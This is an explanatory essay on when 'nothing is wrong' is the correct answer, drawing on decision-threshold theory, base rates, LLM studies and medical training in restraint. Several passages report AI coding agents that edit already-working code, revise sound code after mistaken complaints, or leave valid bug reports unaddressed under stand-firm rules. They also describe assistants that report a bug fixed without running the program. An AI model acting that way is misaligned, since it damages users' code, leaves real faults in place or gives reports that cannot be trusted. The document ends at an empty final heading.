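# Teaching AI systems when the right answer is that nothing is wrong

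## What a null finding is and when it is the right answer

A null finding is a report, made after looking, that a fault, disease or need for action is absent. A radiologist gives one when a scan shows no tumour, and a code reviewer gives one when a program does what it should. AI systems now have to give them too, because people sometimes ask them to debug code that works or explain symptoms that don't indicate a problem. But a null finding is easy to give without checking, because "nothing is wrong" reads the same whether or not anyone looked.

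Suppose a user reports that a program crashes on a certain kind of file, and a coding assistant is asked to resolve the report. Another developer fixed the crash last week, but nobody closed the report. The assistant should run the steps in the report, see that the crash no longer happens, perhaps find the fix in the project's history, and report that the bug is already fixed, leaving the code alone. This situation is ordinary. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built a test from already-fixed bugs, and in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* they cite an estimate that duplicates can make up as much as 49% of bug reports. Not every duplicate concerns a fixed bug, but an assistant that assumes every report describes a current bug will end up editing a lot of working code.

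### Three answers that leave the code unchanged

If the assistant returns the program unchanged, it may be claiming that nothing is wrong with the program, because it ran the steps that were supposed to cause the crash and no crash occurred.

"I cannot tell" is a claim about the evidence. If the program's libraries will not install, for example, the assistant cannot run anything and has no grounds for saying whether the crash persists. Declining to judge is then the honest answer. It is also useful, because the maintainer learns that somebody still has to look.

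A reviewer who answers "something is there but needs no action" acknowledges the fault and also judges what to do about it. For example, the crash still happens, but only in a part of the program the team will delete next month.

A test that counts only edits cannot distinguish a null finding from declining to judge, because the edit is empty in both cases. The word "abstention" can also confuse the two. Gloaguen and colleagues use it for submitting no meaningful change to the code, while much other research uses it for refusing to answer when unsure. The difference matters for marking because a null finding is false if the fault is there, while declining to judge can be unnecessary but not false.

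Medicine has a familiar example of a real finding that calls for no treatment. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) describe a healthy 40-year-old woman who comes to an emergency department with chest pain. A routine urine culture grows large numbers of *E. coli*, though she has no symptoms of a urinary infection. It would be false to report that there are no bacteria, but the chance that they go on to cause symptoms is only about 6%, and Nixon and colleagues recommend watchful waiting rather than antibiotics.

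In that case, the probability is that something will cause trouble, rather than that it is present. Anyone who asks for a verdict has to decide which of the two they want. A code reviewer that lists every untidy variable name is right that they are all present, but its reports are nearly useless to someone who wants to know whether the program works.

### False alarms, misses and the base rate

A false alarm, or false positive, is a report of a problem that is not there. A miss, or false negative, is a report that nothing is wrong when there is a problem. Misses lower a reviewer's sensitivity, which is the share of real problems the reviewer reports. False alarms lower the reviewer's specificity, which is the share of problem-free cases the reviewer reports as problem-free. The base rate, which medical writers call prevalence, is the share of cases that have a problem, and it does not depend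 on the reviewer's skill.

Consider a reviewer who goes through 1,000 files, of which 20 are faulty, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each.

| | Reports a fault | Reports nothing wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty files | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound files | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The reviewer finds 18 of the 20 faults. It also raises false alarms on 10% of the 980 cases without a fault, which makes 98 false alarms, nearly five times the number of real faults. Only 18 of its 116 fault reports are right, about 16%, while 882 of its 884 null findings are right, or 99.8%.

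That last figure overstates the reviewer's skill, because someone who answered "nothing wrong" every time without opening a file would be right about 98% of them. That person would even have more correct verdicts overall, 980 to the reviewer's 900. The useful comparison is between the chance of a fault before the review, which was 2% for each file, and the chance after it. After a null finding from the reviewer, the chance is 2 in 884, or roughly 0.2%, which is about a ninefold reduction. A null finding from someone who never opened the file leaves the chance at 2%.

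If 500 of the 1,000 files were faulty instead, the same reviewer would find 450 faults, miss 50 and raise 50 false alarms, so its fault reports and its null findings would each be right 90% of the time. The reliability of a medical test's results also depends on how common the condition is. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide for makers of such tests, gives the example of a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. When half the people tested have the condition, 82% of positive results and 89% of negative results are right. When 5% have it, 19% of positive results and 99% of negative results are right.

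This arithmetic holds sensitivity and specificity constant. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises treating them as stable for practical purposes, though it grants that features of a study or a population can shift them. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* explains that in tuberculosis testing, prevalence determines the absolute numbers of missed cases and of healthy people treated unnecessarily, whatever the test's accuracy. In the file example, misses rose from 2 to 50 although the reviewer had not changed.

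At the extreme, every case in a set has something wrong with it. The base rate of problems is then 100%, so every null finding is a miss, and a reviewer who has practised only on such cases has had no chance to learn when a null finding is right.

### The action threshold

Whether a 16% chance of a fault is enough to act on depends on how much harm it does to act when nothing is wrong, and how much it does to leave a real fault alone. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how in two papers in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The earlier one, "Therapeutic Decision Making" (1975), concerns a doctor who must either treat or not treat a patient who may have a disease.

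Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the argument with four utilities, numbers that express how good each outcome is. U1 is the utility of treating a sick patient and U2 that of treating a healthy one. U3 is the utility of leaving a sick patient untreated and U4 that of leaving a healthy patient alone. If p is the probability of disease, each choice has an expected utility, the average of its two outcomes weighted by how likely they are:

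- Treat: p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2
- Do not treat: p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

Let B, the benefit of treating the sick, be U1 − U3, and let H, the harm of treating the healthy, be U4 − U2. Subtract one line from the other, and treating comes out ahead when p × B is larger than (1 − p) × H. Gathering the terms in p gives the rule:

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of a problem above which acting has a better expected result than not acting. (Djulbegovic and colleagues write it in the equivalent form 1/(1 + B/H).) The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H. It is 50% if the benefit and harm are equal, and 10% if the benefit is nine times the harm. For the coding assistant, H is the harm from a needless edit, including any new bug it introduces, and B is the benefit of fixing a real bug.

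Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, gives estimates for treating deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can break loose and kill, with a blood thinner. A patient with a clot has a 10% risk of dying soon if untreated and a 2% risk if treated. A patient without a clot has a 1% risk of fatal bleeding on the drug and none without it. So B is 8 percentage points, H is 1, and the threshold is 1/9, or about 11%.

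Those estimates are uncertain, so Habbema considers ratios of benefit to harm from 15:1 to 5:1. The treatment threshold then ranges from 1/16, about 6%, to 1/6, just under 17%. If a patient has a 10% chance of a clot, the doctor should treat at a ratio of 15:1 but not at 5:1. Whether it is right to leave things alone can therefore depend on the ratio, even when the condition of the patient's leg is the same.

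Doctors reason roughly this way without the algebra. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which clinicians may treat even when it is not very probable, with a suspicious spot on the lung, for which they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, tested the idea on 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians. Each read three versions of a case of possible pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, with the probability set at 50% every time. In the base version, 98% said they would treat. This fell to 39% when treatment did more harm relative to its benefit, and rose to 100% when it did less. The threshold predicts the direction of these changes but not quite their size. Treatment was still the better choice by the calculated threshold in the more harmful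 version, so the 61% who held back were too cautious by that standard. A model that mixed calculation with anticipated regret and intuition fitted the answers better.

The rule can also be used in reverse, which helps when nobody can put numbers on the harms. Nixon and colleagues take the probability p that action is needed and compute (1 − p)/p. Acting makes sense only if failing to act when needed would be at least that many times as bad as acting needlessly. For the woman with bacteria in her urine, the ratio is 0.94/0.06, or about 16. They judge that leaving her untreated is not 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly, given the side effects of antibiotics and the spread of resistance.

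By the same calculation for the 1,000 files, acting on a reviewer's report of a fault is worthwhile if missing a fault is more than about 5.4 times as bad as acting needlessly. After a null finding, acting is worthwhile only if missing a fault is more than 441 times as bad. A missed fault in most software isn't that serious, so no further action is needed. In pacemaker software it may be, and a team could reasonably order a second review of files that a competent reviewer has passed.

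### Where "I cannot tell" fits

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added testing first to the options of treating and not treating, which replaced the single threshold with two. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing when the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treat without testing when it is above the upper one, and test only when it falls between them.

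In Habbema's example, venography, an X-ray of the veins, settles whether there is a clot but kills an estimated 0.2% of patients. Compared with doing nothing, testing gives patients who have a clot the 8-point benefit of treatment. If p is the probability of a clot, the average gain is 8 × p points, which exceeds the test's 0.2-point risk when p is above 2.5%. Compared with treating immediately, testing spares patients without a clot the 1-point risk of bleeding. That average gain is 1 × (1 − p) points, which exceeds 0.2 when p is below 80%.

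If the probability of a clot is between 2.5% and 80%, the right answer for this patient is to test further. Below 2.5%, it is to stop, even though nobody has proved that there is no clot. A reviewer who keeps saying "I cannot tell" at a probability of 1% because certainty is unavailable is also making a mistake, and a more serious one if each extra check has drawbacks. If no further test exists, the doctor has a single threshold of 11% and must decide by whether the probability is above or below it, whatever doubt remains.

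A model may also be unable to tell what to do because it doesn't know the costs of a mistake, even when the facts are as clear as they will get. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) contains an exercise in which a model must choose between ACT and HOLD, but first has to identify whether it lacks the cost of a false alarm, the cost of a miss, both or neither. If either cost is missing, the probability alone doesn't settle the choice. The exercise then sets the cost of a false alarm at 20 and the cost of a miss at 80. At a probability of 0.30, acting has an expected cost of 0.70 × 20 = 14 and holding has an expected cost of 0.30 × 80 = 24, so the model should act. If the two costs are swapped, the expected cost of acting rises to 56 and that of holding falls to 6, so the model should hold even though the probability is still 0.30.

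Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, note that the threshold in the 1975 paper assumes a single illness that the patient either has or lacks, an effective treatment, and finite benefits and harms on a common scale. They add that people understand probabilities poorly and have trouble measuring utilities. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out in their 2018 paper that the formula also requires the probability of the disease to be independent of how bad its consequences are. When doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second clot, the formula counts the event twice, once as a probability and once as a harm. The paper proposes a different threshold for these cases, based on the risk of the event itself.

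If a code reviewer takes "bug" to mean "behaviour bad enough to fix", their estimate of the chance of a bug already reflects the consequences of fixing it or leaving it, and using those consequences again to set the threshold counts them twice. Doctors may do something similar. In an earlier survey, 553 practitioners greatly overestimated the probability of disease in written cases. Nixon and colleagues suggest that the respondents were partly reporting how willing they would be to act. If so, the inflated estimates imply that doctors regard a missed case as about 16 to 21 times as bad as a needless treatment, depending on the disease. This is still a hypothesis, but it is a good reason to ask a reviewer for the probability and the recommendation separately.

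### Whether models' judgments follow the costs

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested whether language models respond to costs as the threshold requires. They turned each of 768 patient records from a public diabetes dataset into a short description, giving details such as age, blood glucose and body mass index. Four models then had to classify each patient's risk of developing diabetes in one word, HIGH or LOW. The models were Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. All four were open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the trained parameters, so outsiders can inspect how the models work.

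Most of the prompts also stated the relative weight of the two errors, for instance that missing a future diabetic is 20 times as bad as flagging someone who will stay healthy. These prompts covered eleven ratios, from 20:1 to 1:20, and three wordings of the statement. With the weight of a miss as B and the weight of a false alarm as H, a ratio of 20:1 sets the threshold just under 5%, while 1:20 sets it at about 95%. A patient with a 30% risk is therefore above the threshold at 20:1 and far below it at 1:20.

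When the models weren't told how serious each kind of error would be, they all leaned towards HIGH. They flagged between 88% and 98% of the patients who had diabetes on record, but also between 51% and 72% of those who did not, so every model gave a null finding to fewer than half of the patients without diabetes. Someone who dreads a missed diagnosis might choose such a setting, so it isn't necessarily an error, but in this case nobody had chosen it.

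The main test compared prompts that called one error 20 times as serious as the other with prompts that called it twice as serious. A model should move towards HIGH when misses become more serious and towards LOW when false alarms do. Of the twelve combinations of model and wording, only the larger Qwen and the larger Llama with the original wording passed. Both models failed when the sentence was paraphrased. With the wording "A missed diagnosis is [X]-fold more serious than an unnecessary alert", raising X from 2 to 20 moved the larger Qwen towards HIGH for only 2 of 768 patients. With the original wording, the smaller Qwen moved towards HIGH by almost exactly the same amount whichever error became more serious. It seems to have responded to the size of the number but not to which error the number described.

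The models had the information. Liu and colleagues applied simple linear readouts to the models' internal activations and recovered the patient's risk about as well as conventional statistical classifiers predict it. They could also recover which error the prompt had described as worse. But the models failed to combine the two when producing an answer. The evidence for this is correlational, as the researchers point out, and in the early layers the readout of which error is worse may partly reflect the different words in the prompts.

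"Classify this patient's risk" is arguably a question about facts, so a model may be right to ignore costs when answering it. That would excuse a model whose answers stayed the same when the costs changed, but not one whose answers shifted in the wrong direction or changed when the question was paraphrased. Liu and colleagues plan to include explicit decisions about action in later work. The tests also check only the direction and order of the changes, so even the two passes do not show that either model put its threshold at H/(H + B).

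A more serious limit is the models' age. All four date from 2024, and they had to answer in one word without reasoning first. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) studied newer models in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, using emergency triage, the decision whether a patient should go to hospital at once. They asked each model for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. From these answers they worked out which ratio of costs best explained the model's choices, then stated a ratio in the prompt to see whether the choices followed it.

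Most of the models did adjust to the stated costs. GPT-5.4 tracked them closely even with minimal reasoning, and DeepSeek's models did so once reasoning was turned on. Claude Fable 5 always shifted in the right direction but not far enough, most visibly at extreme ratios such as 100:1. GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning barely moved. So the failure that Liu and colleagues found is not inherent to language models, but users can't assume that a given model will avoid it.

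Yamin and colleagues also show how much an unstated threshold can matter. In an earlier study, ChatGPT Health, a consumer service reportedly running on GPT-5-mini at the time, had caught only about 48% of clear emergencies, with false alarms in about 10% of the other cases. Yet GPT-5-mini ranked the cases by urgency very well. When the researchers told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Much of what looked like poor diagnosis was a high threshold for referral. The threshold was not the full explanation, because even at the same false-alarm rate the service caught fewer emergencies than the model's own probabilities would have allowed, and the researchers could not reproduce the service's exact configuration. Other models, not told how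 to weigh the two errors, caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and raised false alarms in 12% to 28% of the other cases.

### Action bias and premature closure

Action bias is a tendency to act when leaving things alone would be better. Gloaguen and colleagues use the term to describe coding agents that edit a program even after recognising that the reported bug is gone.

Premature closure means settling on a conclusion, including "nothing is wrong", before checking it adequately. A coding assistant does this when it sees a recent change that mentions the bug, assumes the bug is fixed, and never runs the program.

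The obvious way to reduce action bias is to make the model more reluctant to report faults, but then it will also report fewer real ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 files, a stern instruction might raise the reviewer's specificity from 90% to 98% and lower its sensitivity from 90% to 60%. False alarms would fall from 98 to about 20, and misses would rise from 2 to 8. Anyone reading the reports would notice and welcome the drop in false alarms, but nobody would notice the extra misses for a while. The instruction is an improvement only if a miss does less than about 13 times as much harm as a false alarm.

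*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents edited their source files after more than half of the mistaken complaints they received. Rules telling the agent to stand firm seemed like a remedy, but one model under such rules left the code unchanged after 54% to 70% of the valid bug reports that arrived while the work was unfinished. Gloaguen and colleagues found the same problem with half-repaired bugs, where an instruction to make no changes if the issue was gone led agents to leave broken code as it was.

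Telling a reviewer to keep looking can prevent premature closure, but it gives the reviewer more chances to imagine a fault as well as to find one. If ten independent checks each pass a sound file 99% of the time, at least one of them will raise a false alarm on nearly 10% of sound files.

Both remedies change how willing the reviewer is to report a problem without helping it tell whether there is one. In the remedy that worked better in *Thinking-in-Bets*, the agent recorded what it had tested for each requirement before it replied to the complaint. It could then defend the parts it had verified and reopen the rest, instead of relying on a general tendency to hold firm or give way. It attempted a fix after all 11 of the valid reports on unfinished work, though 11 is a small sample.

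## How doctors learn to hold back

Doctors also make both kinds of mistake, treating people who would have recovered anyway and reassuring people who turn out to be ill. Textbook cases show students when to act much more often than when to leave a patient alone, so doctors have to learn restraint elsewhere. Researchers have studied where they learn it mostly by comparing doctors who trained or worked in different places, and in a few cases by experiment.

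### An exam score for restraint

Doctors who specialise in internal medicine in the United States can take the American Board of Internal Medicine's certifying exam after residency, the years of supervised hospital work that follow medical school. Many of its questions describe a patient and ask what to do next. For some of these, the right answer is the least aggressive option listed, such as watching the patient for a while. In *The association between residency training and internists' ability to practice conservatively* (2014), Sirovich, Lipner and colleagues grouped these questions into a scale they named Appropriately Conservative Management.

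The right answer on this scale is sometimes that the patient has a real illness that will pass without treatment, or needs the cheaper of two drugs, rather than that nothing is wrong. A doctor who tends to do too much will still get these questions wrong, so the score is a rough measure of resistance to action bias.

Taken alone, this score would give full marks to someone who picked the mildest option every time without knowing any medicine, much like the reviewer who calls every file sound without opening it. Sirovich and colleagues therefore also scored the questions whose right answer was the most aggressive option, where the same strategy would earn nothing. The American College of Physicians faced the same problem when it helped build a "high value care" score from 38 of the 340 questions on a 2012 exam for residents. The right answer to most of the 38 was to manage the patient conservatively,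 but Cynthia Smith, an educator at the college, told the trade magazine Repertoire that the set deliberately included some questions for which that answer was wrong.

Sirovich and colleagues studied 6,639 doctors from 357 residency programmes who first took the certifying exam in 2007. They measured how intensively doctors practised around each programme by the average number of doctor visits that older patients in the region received in their last six months of life. All of these patients were close to death, so differences in visits should reflect local habits more than differences in illness. The researchers also sorted the programmes into four tiers by their graduates' results on the rest of the exam, to compare programmes whose graduates knew about the same amount of medicine.

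In every tier, graduates from lower-intensity regions did better on the conservative questions. In the weakest tier, the average score was at the 38th percentile for programmes in the lowest-intensity regions and at the 22nd for those in the highest. In the second tier, the averages were at the 75th and 48th percentiles.

Graduates from low-intensity regions also tended to do slightly better on questions where the patient needed aggressive care, in three of the four tiers. This surprised the researchers, according to Geisel School of Medicine's *Residency Training Predicts Physicians’ Ability to Practice Conservatively*. If training in a low-intensity region had only made doctors more reluctant to act, these graduates should have done worse on those questions. They seem to have been better at telling which patients needed aggressive care and which didn't.

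Differences in medical knowledge could also explain the pattern. Doctors who know slightly more medicine will do better on both kinds of question, and grouping them into four tiers only roughly controls for knowledge. This probably isn't the full explanation, because the pattern was stronger for the conservative questions than for the aggressive ones. But applicants and programmes also choose each other, and students who are already cautious may prefer hospitals where people practise cautiously. Nobody assigned these doctors to regions at random, so the study can't separate the effects of training from differences in who trained where.

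### Whether restraint lasts

*Association of Regional Practice Environment Intensity and the Ability of Internists* (Weng, Van Parys and colleagues, 2020) covers 2,714 doctors who had left the region where they trained. They first took the certifying exam in 2002 and, after moving, took another 9 to 13 years later to keep their certification. The researchers tested whether a doctor's later score on the conservative questions depended on the new region, after adjusting for the same doctor's 2002 score. Comparing doctors with their own earlier results partly addresses the concern that different kinds of doctors chose different residencies.

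Doctors who had moved to the highest-intensity fifth of regions scored 0.22 standard deviations lower than those who had moved to the lowest-intensity fifth, a difference between the 44th and 53rd percentiles. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) The gap shrank to 0.18 when Weng and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as sex, specialty, working hours and type of practice.

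That difference of 0.22 standard deviations is small, a little less than half a question per exam. One standard deviation on this scale means getting about 13% more of the conservative questions right, and each exam had an average of only 16 of them. The difference may still matter across the thousands of decisions a doctor makes in a year, but it would be impossible to see in any one doctor.

The gap may also have little to do with restraint in particular. Scores on the whole exam differed by almost the same amount, 0.21 standard deviations, and the researchers found a very similar pattern when they removed all the management questions. Doctors in high-intensity regions may have kept up less well with medicine. Weng and colleagues suggest that these doctors have less time to study, or that they refer so many patients to specialists that they get less practice managing such patients. They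 also can't rule out that good exam results count for more in low-intensity regions, which would give doctors there a reason to prepare harder.

The results for the 1,146 doctors who stayed where they had trained are harder to interpret. Their overall scores were again about 0.20 standard deviations lower in the highest-intensity regions, but their conservative scores showed no difference. Weng and colleagues think that an unchanging environment reinforces whatever habits a doctor already has. This is plausible, since their 2002 scores already reflected the region where they stayed. But the estimate for conservative scores is imprecise and compatible with a gap of up to 0.15 in either direction.

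A doctor's immediate surroundings may matter as well as the region. Among the doctors who had moved, those who worked alone scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on the conservative questions than those in group practices, nearly as large a gap as the one between the quietest and busiest regions. One possible reason is that doctors in a group have colleagues who may ask why a test was necessary. But the gap may have other causes, since doctors choose whether to work alone and the solo doctors also did worse on the exam as a whole.

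### Practising on normal X-rays

Researchers can choose which X-rays a student practises on more easily than they can assign doctors to regions. Teaching collections consist mostly of abnormal X-rays, while most of the X-rays a doctor sees in an emergency department are normal. A student working through a teaching collection therefore knows that each X-ray probably shows an abnormality.

Martin Pusic and colleagues (2012) varied the share of abnormal films in practice sets for emergency residents, who already had some experience. According to van Geel, Kok and colleagues (2019), in *Chest X-ray evaluation training*, residents who practised mostly on abnormal films ended up with higher sensitivity, and those who practised mostly on normal films with higher specificity. Boutis, Cano and colleagues (2016), whose team includes Pusic, add in *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal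 radiographs using a pediatric example* that practising on more normal films led to more missed fractures, and that the best mix was between 50% and 70% abnormal.

Van Geel and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 103 third-year medical students in Maastricht who had no formal training in reading chest X-rays. Each student practised on 20 films and learned the right answer after each one. For half of the groups, 30% of the practice films were normal, and for the other half 70% were. Twelve of the practice films were the same for everyone. The students also watched a 23-minute lecture, either before or after practising. Five minutes after the training, they all took a test of 20 new films, 12 of which were normal. The researchers assigned students to groups at random and never told them how many films were normal.

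| Normal films in practice | Lecture | Sensitivity | Specificity | Abnormal films with the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | After practice | 97.5% | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| 70% | After practice | 89.1% | 65.2% | 48.9% |
| 30% | Before practice | 96.7% | 58.3% | 52.9% |
| 70% | Before practice | 89.6% | 72.8% | 52.5% |

Practising on mostly normal films raised specificity by 13 to 15 percentage points and lowered sensitivity by 7 or 8. The students who practised on mostly abnormal films flagged almost every diseased chest, along with nearly half of the healthy ones. They had probably just become more inclined to call a film abnormal. The last column shows no clear difference between the groups in how often they named the disease correctly, which they should have done more often if practice on abnormal films had taught them to see disease better.

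Which training is better depends on where the students will work. Suppose that 5% of the films in a clinic are abnormal, and that the students keep the sensitivity and specificity they had on the test. In 1,000 films, those who practised on mostly normal films would raise about 128 fewer false alarms than the other group and miss about 4 more abnormal films. Their training is better unless a miss is more than about 34 times as bad as a false alarm. If half of the films are abnormal, the same students would raise about 68 fewer false alarms and miss about 38 more abnormal films, so their training is better only if a miss is less than 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. Van Geel and colleagues therefore advise teachers to match the practice set to the work students will do.

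Students who watched the lecture before working through the films had a specificity 6 to 8 points higher than those who watched it afterwards, with no measurable loss of sensitivity. Van Geel and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought students would learn more by struggling with the films first. The effect was weaker than that of the film mix and could more easily be due to chance. If it holds up, it suggests that explaining what normal and abnormal films look like can reduce false alarms without the misses that came from changing the mix. The test followed so soon after the training that the experiment can't show whether either effect would last a month.

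Normal films can also be hard to read. Boutis and colleagues asked 130 people, mostly medical students but also residents, emergency physicians and radiologists, to judge children's ankle X-rays from a bank of 234. They correctly judged 76% of the normal films and 52% of the abnormal ones. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because for an abnormal film they also had to mark the right place. Normal and abnormal films overlapped considerably in difficulty, and some normal films were among the hardest in the bank. Normal ankles were harder to recognise when the child was younger, had tenderness over the outer ankle bone, or had a visible separate centre of bone growth.

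Participants took an average of 27 seconds over a normal film and 28 over an abnormal one, and they were no more confident about one kind than the other. So recognising a normal ankle took effort, and participants got better at it with practice. Boutis and colleagues recommend a large share of normal films for beginners. They think more experienced learners can do with fewer, provided these are difficult.

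Specialists' judgment can shift too. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists read a training set of breast X-rays with immediate feedback, then a second set. On the second set, their sensitivity was 11.4% higher, but their specificity was 18.5% lower, and a measure of how well they separated cancers from healthy breasts fell by 5.4%. Reporting only the gain in sensitivity would have made the training look successful. The two sets contained different cases, which may account for some of the change.

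In breast screening, fewer than 1 in 100 women has cancer, so a radiologist can read 100 cases without finding a cancer. A radiologist interviewed for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* said that academic training doesn't usually cover reading normal cases. Radiologists in the study said they made up for this with workshops, courses and their own reading.

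A low base rate can make problems harder to find, even for someone who has finished training. Boutis and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had more trouble finding a nodule on the same chest X-ray when it was mixed in with many normal films than when they knew a nodule was likely. Training on a realistic share of normal cases may therefore make readers look less carefully, because they have learned to expect nothing wrong.

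### Tolerating uncertainty

A doctor who decides that a patient needs nothing usually still has some doubt. A doctor who finds that doubt hard to bear can nearly always order another test. Medical educators use the term "tolerance of uncertainty" for the ability to keep making reasonable decisions while knowing that one of them may be wrong.

Researchers usually measure doctors' reactions to uncertainty by questionnaire. The Physicians' Reactions to Uncertainty scales, for example, ask doctors how much they agree with statements about stress from uncertainty and worry over bad outcomes. These scales record how doctors feel, whereas the script concordance test compares their judgments with those of an expert panel. Dine, Bellini and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Correlations of Physicians' Practice Intensity and Certainty During Residency Training*, cite earlier research that linked higher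 stress scores and a stronger dislike of risk to greater use of tests and other resources.

Dine and colleagues wanted to know how much such traits matter compared with where a doctor trains. They sent a survey to 690 doctors in seven internal medicine programmes in and around Philadelphia, and 325 replied. The survey described 23 patients and asked whether the doctor would order a particular test, treatment or consultation for each. Most of the cases came from a larger set the team had written on low-value care. The possible answers ranged from "definitely yes" to "definitely no". Each doctor's average answer measured how intensively they practised, and their share of "definitely" answers measured their certainty.

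Everything the researchers measured explained 27.3% of the variation in practice intensity. The residency programme accounted for about 13 percentage points of that, and all the psychological measures together accounted for just under 3. The paper is inconsistent about whether any single trait mattered. Its abstract reports no trait with a significant independent link to intensity, but its results section reports one for neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions.

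For certainty, the balance was reversed, with psychological measures accounting for almost two thirds of the variation that the researchers could explain and the residency programme for only 8%. Certainty was almost unrelated to practice intensity, so a doctor who was sure of most answers was about as likely to order a test as one who was sure of few. The correlation was −0.045, where zero means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

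Doctors who had finished their first year of residency ordered less testing than first-year doctors did, but they were no more certain of their answers. This makes it doubtful that doctors need to become comfortable with uncertainty before they can hold back. Dine and colleagues suggest that reducing unnecessary testing may require changing the system doctors work in rather than targeting their personalities. However, they compared groups of doctors at a single point in time and did not test a course of teaching. Fewer than half of the doctors replied, and those who did answered questions about imaginary patients.

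Discomfort with uncertainty can also make a doctor do too little. Leaving things as they are may feel safer when a treatment's harms are easy to picture and its benefits are uncertain. De las Cuevas (2026) describes this pattern in psychiatry in *When Doing Nothing Feels Safer*. A severe reaction to a new drug is easy to connect with the decision to prescribe it, but another year of illness on the old drug is hard to trace to a decision. De las Cuevas says that researchers have not yet measured how much this contributes to poor care in psychiatry, and that discomfort with a patient's persistent symptoms can also push doctors towards too much treatment.

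### Watchful waiting and clinical inertia

Watchful waiting means leaving a condition untreated while checking whether it gets better or worse. It suits the woman in the earlier example, who has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms. Gerben Keijzers and other emergency physicians call this kind of decision "deliberate clinical inertia" to stress that the doctor has chosen to hold back rather than merely failed to act.

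Holding back properly takes some work. According to De las Cuevas, appropriate caution is reasoned, proportionate to the risks, limited in time and accompanied by explicit criteria for review. The doctor has to judge that the illness may well improve without treatment, or that treating it now would probably do more harm than good, and then decide when to look again and what would change the plan. For example, the doctor might tell a patient with a cough to come back in ten days, or sooner if they have trouble breathing. Just telling the patient that it is probably nothing would not meet these conditions, even if the cough went away.

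The opposite failure is clinical inertia, in which a doctor recognises a problem but does nothing, or fails to start or strengthen a treatment that the patient needs. It is a serious concern in long-term conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, where a patient can feel well for years while the damage builds up. *Clinical inertia in general practice, a matter of debate* (Aujoulat, Jacquemin and colleagues, 2015) cites a suggestion that inertia in treating diabetes, blood pressure and blood fats may contribute to as many as 80% of heart attacks and strokes, though the figure depends on how one counts inertia.

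Inertia is hard to count. Researchers usually look for patients whose blood pressure, for example, stayed above the recommended target while their prescription did not change. But a prescription stays the same whether the doctor forgot about it or thought carefully and decided not to change it. Aujoulat and colleagues argue that nobody can tell the two cases apart without examining the doctor's reasons. They quote a stricter definition by Gérard Reach, under which inaction is true inertia only if a recommendation exists and the doctor knows it, believes it applies to this patient and has the means to follow it, but still does not.

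By that standard, a coding assistant that never runs the program shows inertia only if it was told to run it and was able to.

In 2012, Aujoulat and colleagues held eight group interviews about inertia with 114 general practitioners in French-speaking Belgium. Many of the doctors disliked the term, and some found it insulting. They agreed that they often departed from guidelines but said they usually had good reasons. One was that a patient already taking several drugs might stop taking all of them if the doctor added another. One doctor described a 75-year-old woman with slightly high blood pressure and blood sugar who was happy with her life and enjoyed a little piece of cake every day. The doctor saw no point in putting her on medication to bring the numbers down. Others complained that following every guideline would mean prescribing more, while the health system was pressing them to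 spend less.

Doctors have an interest in describing their own inaction as wise, and the researchers did not check what happened to the patients. The interviews show that reasoned inaction exists, but they can't establish how common it is. They are more credible because the same doctors also described cases in which they had no good reason for holding back. One said that after 30 or 35 patients in a day, he or she was tempted to play down a borderline blood pressure and put it off until next time. Another, running late, discovered that a patient's husband had poor results from a diabetes test done two months earlier, and told her to come back another day. A third admitted to not prescribing paracetamol in the cheaper reimbursed form because the paperwork was at the bottom of a pile.

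The inertia the doctors admitted to was mostly a failure to investigate a problem in time, and less often a failure to prescribe more. They blamed tiredness, lack of time, and a sense of powerlessness with patients who ignored their advice. Knowing the guidelines better would not have helped much in such cases. The doctor at the end of a long day knew what a borderline blood pressure might mean but did not want to deal with it.

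De las Cuevas adds that inertia can mean failing to stop a treatment. A patient may stay for years on a drug that does little except cause side effects, because nobody has reconsidered it. The doctor is then overtreating by leaving things unchanged, so leaving things unchanged is a poor measure of restraint, in medicine as in code. De las Cuevas proposes these distinctions, but nobody has yet turned them into a tested tool for sorting real patient records.

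### Exam answers, daily practice and AI models

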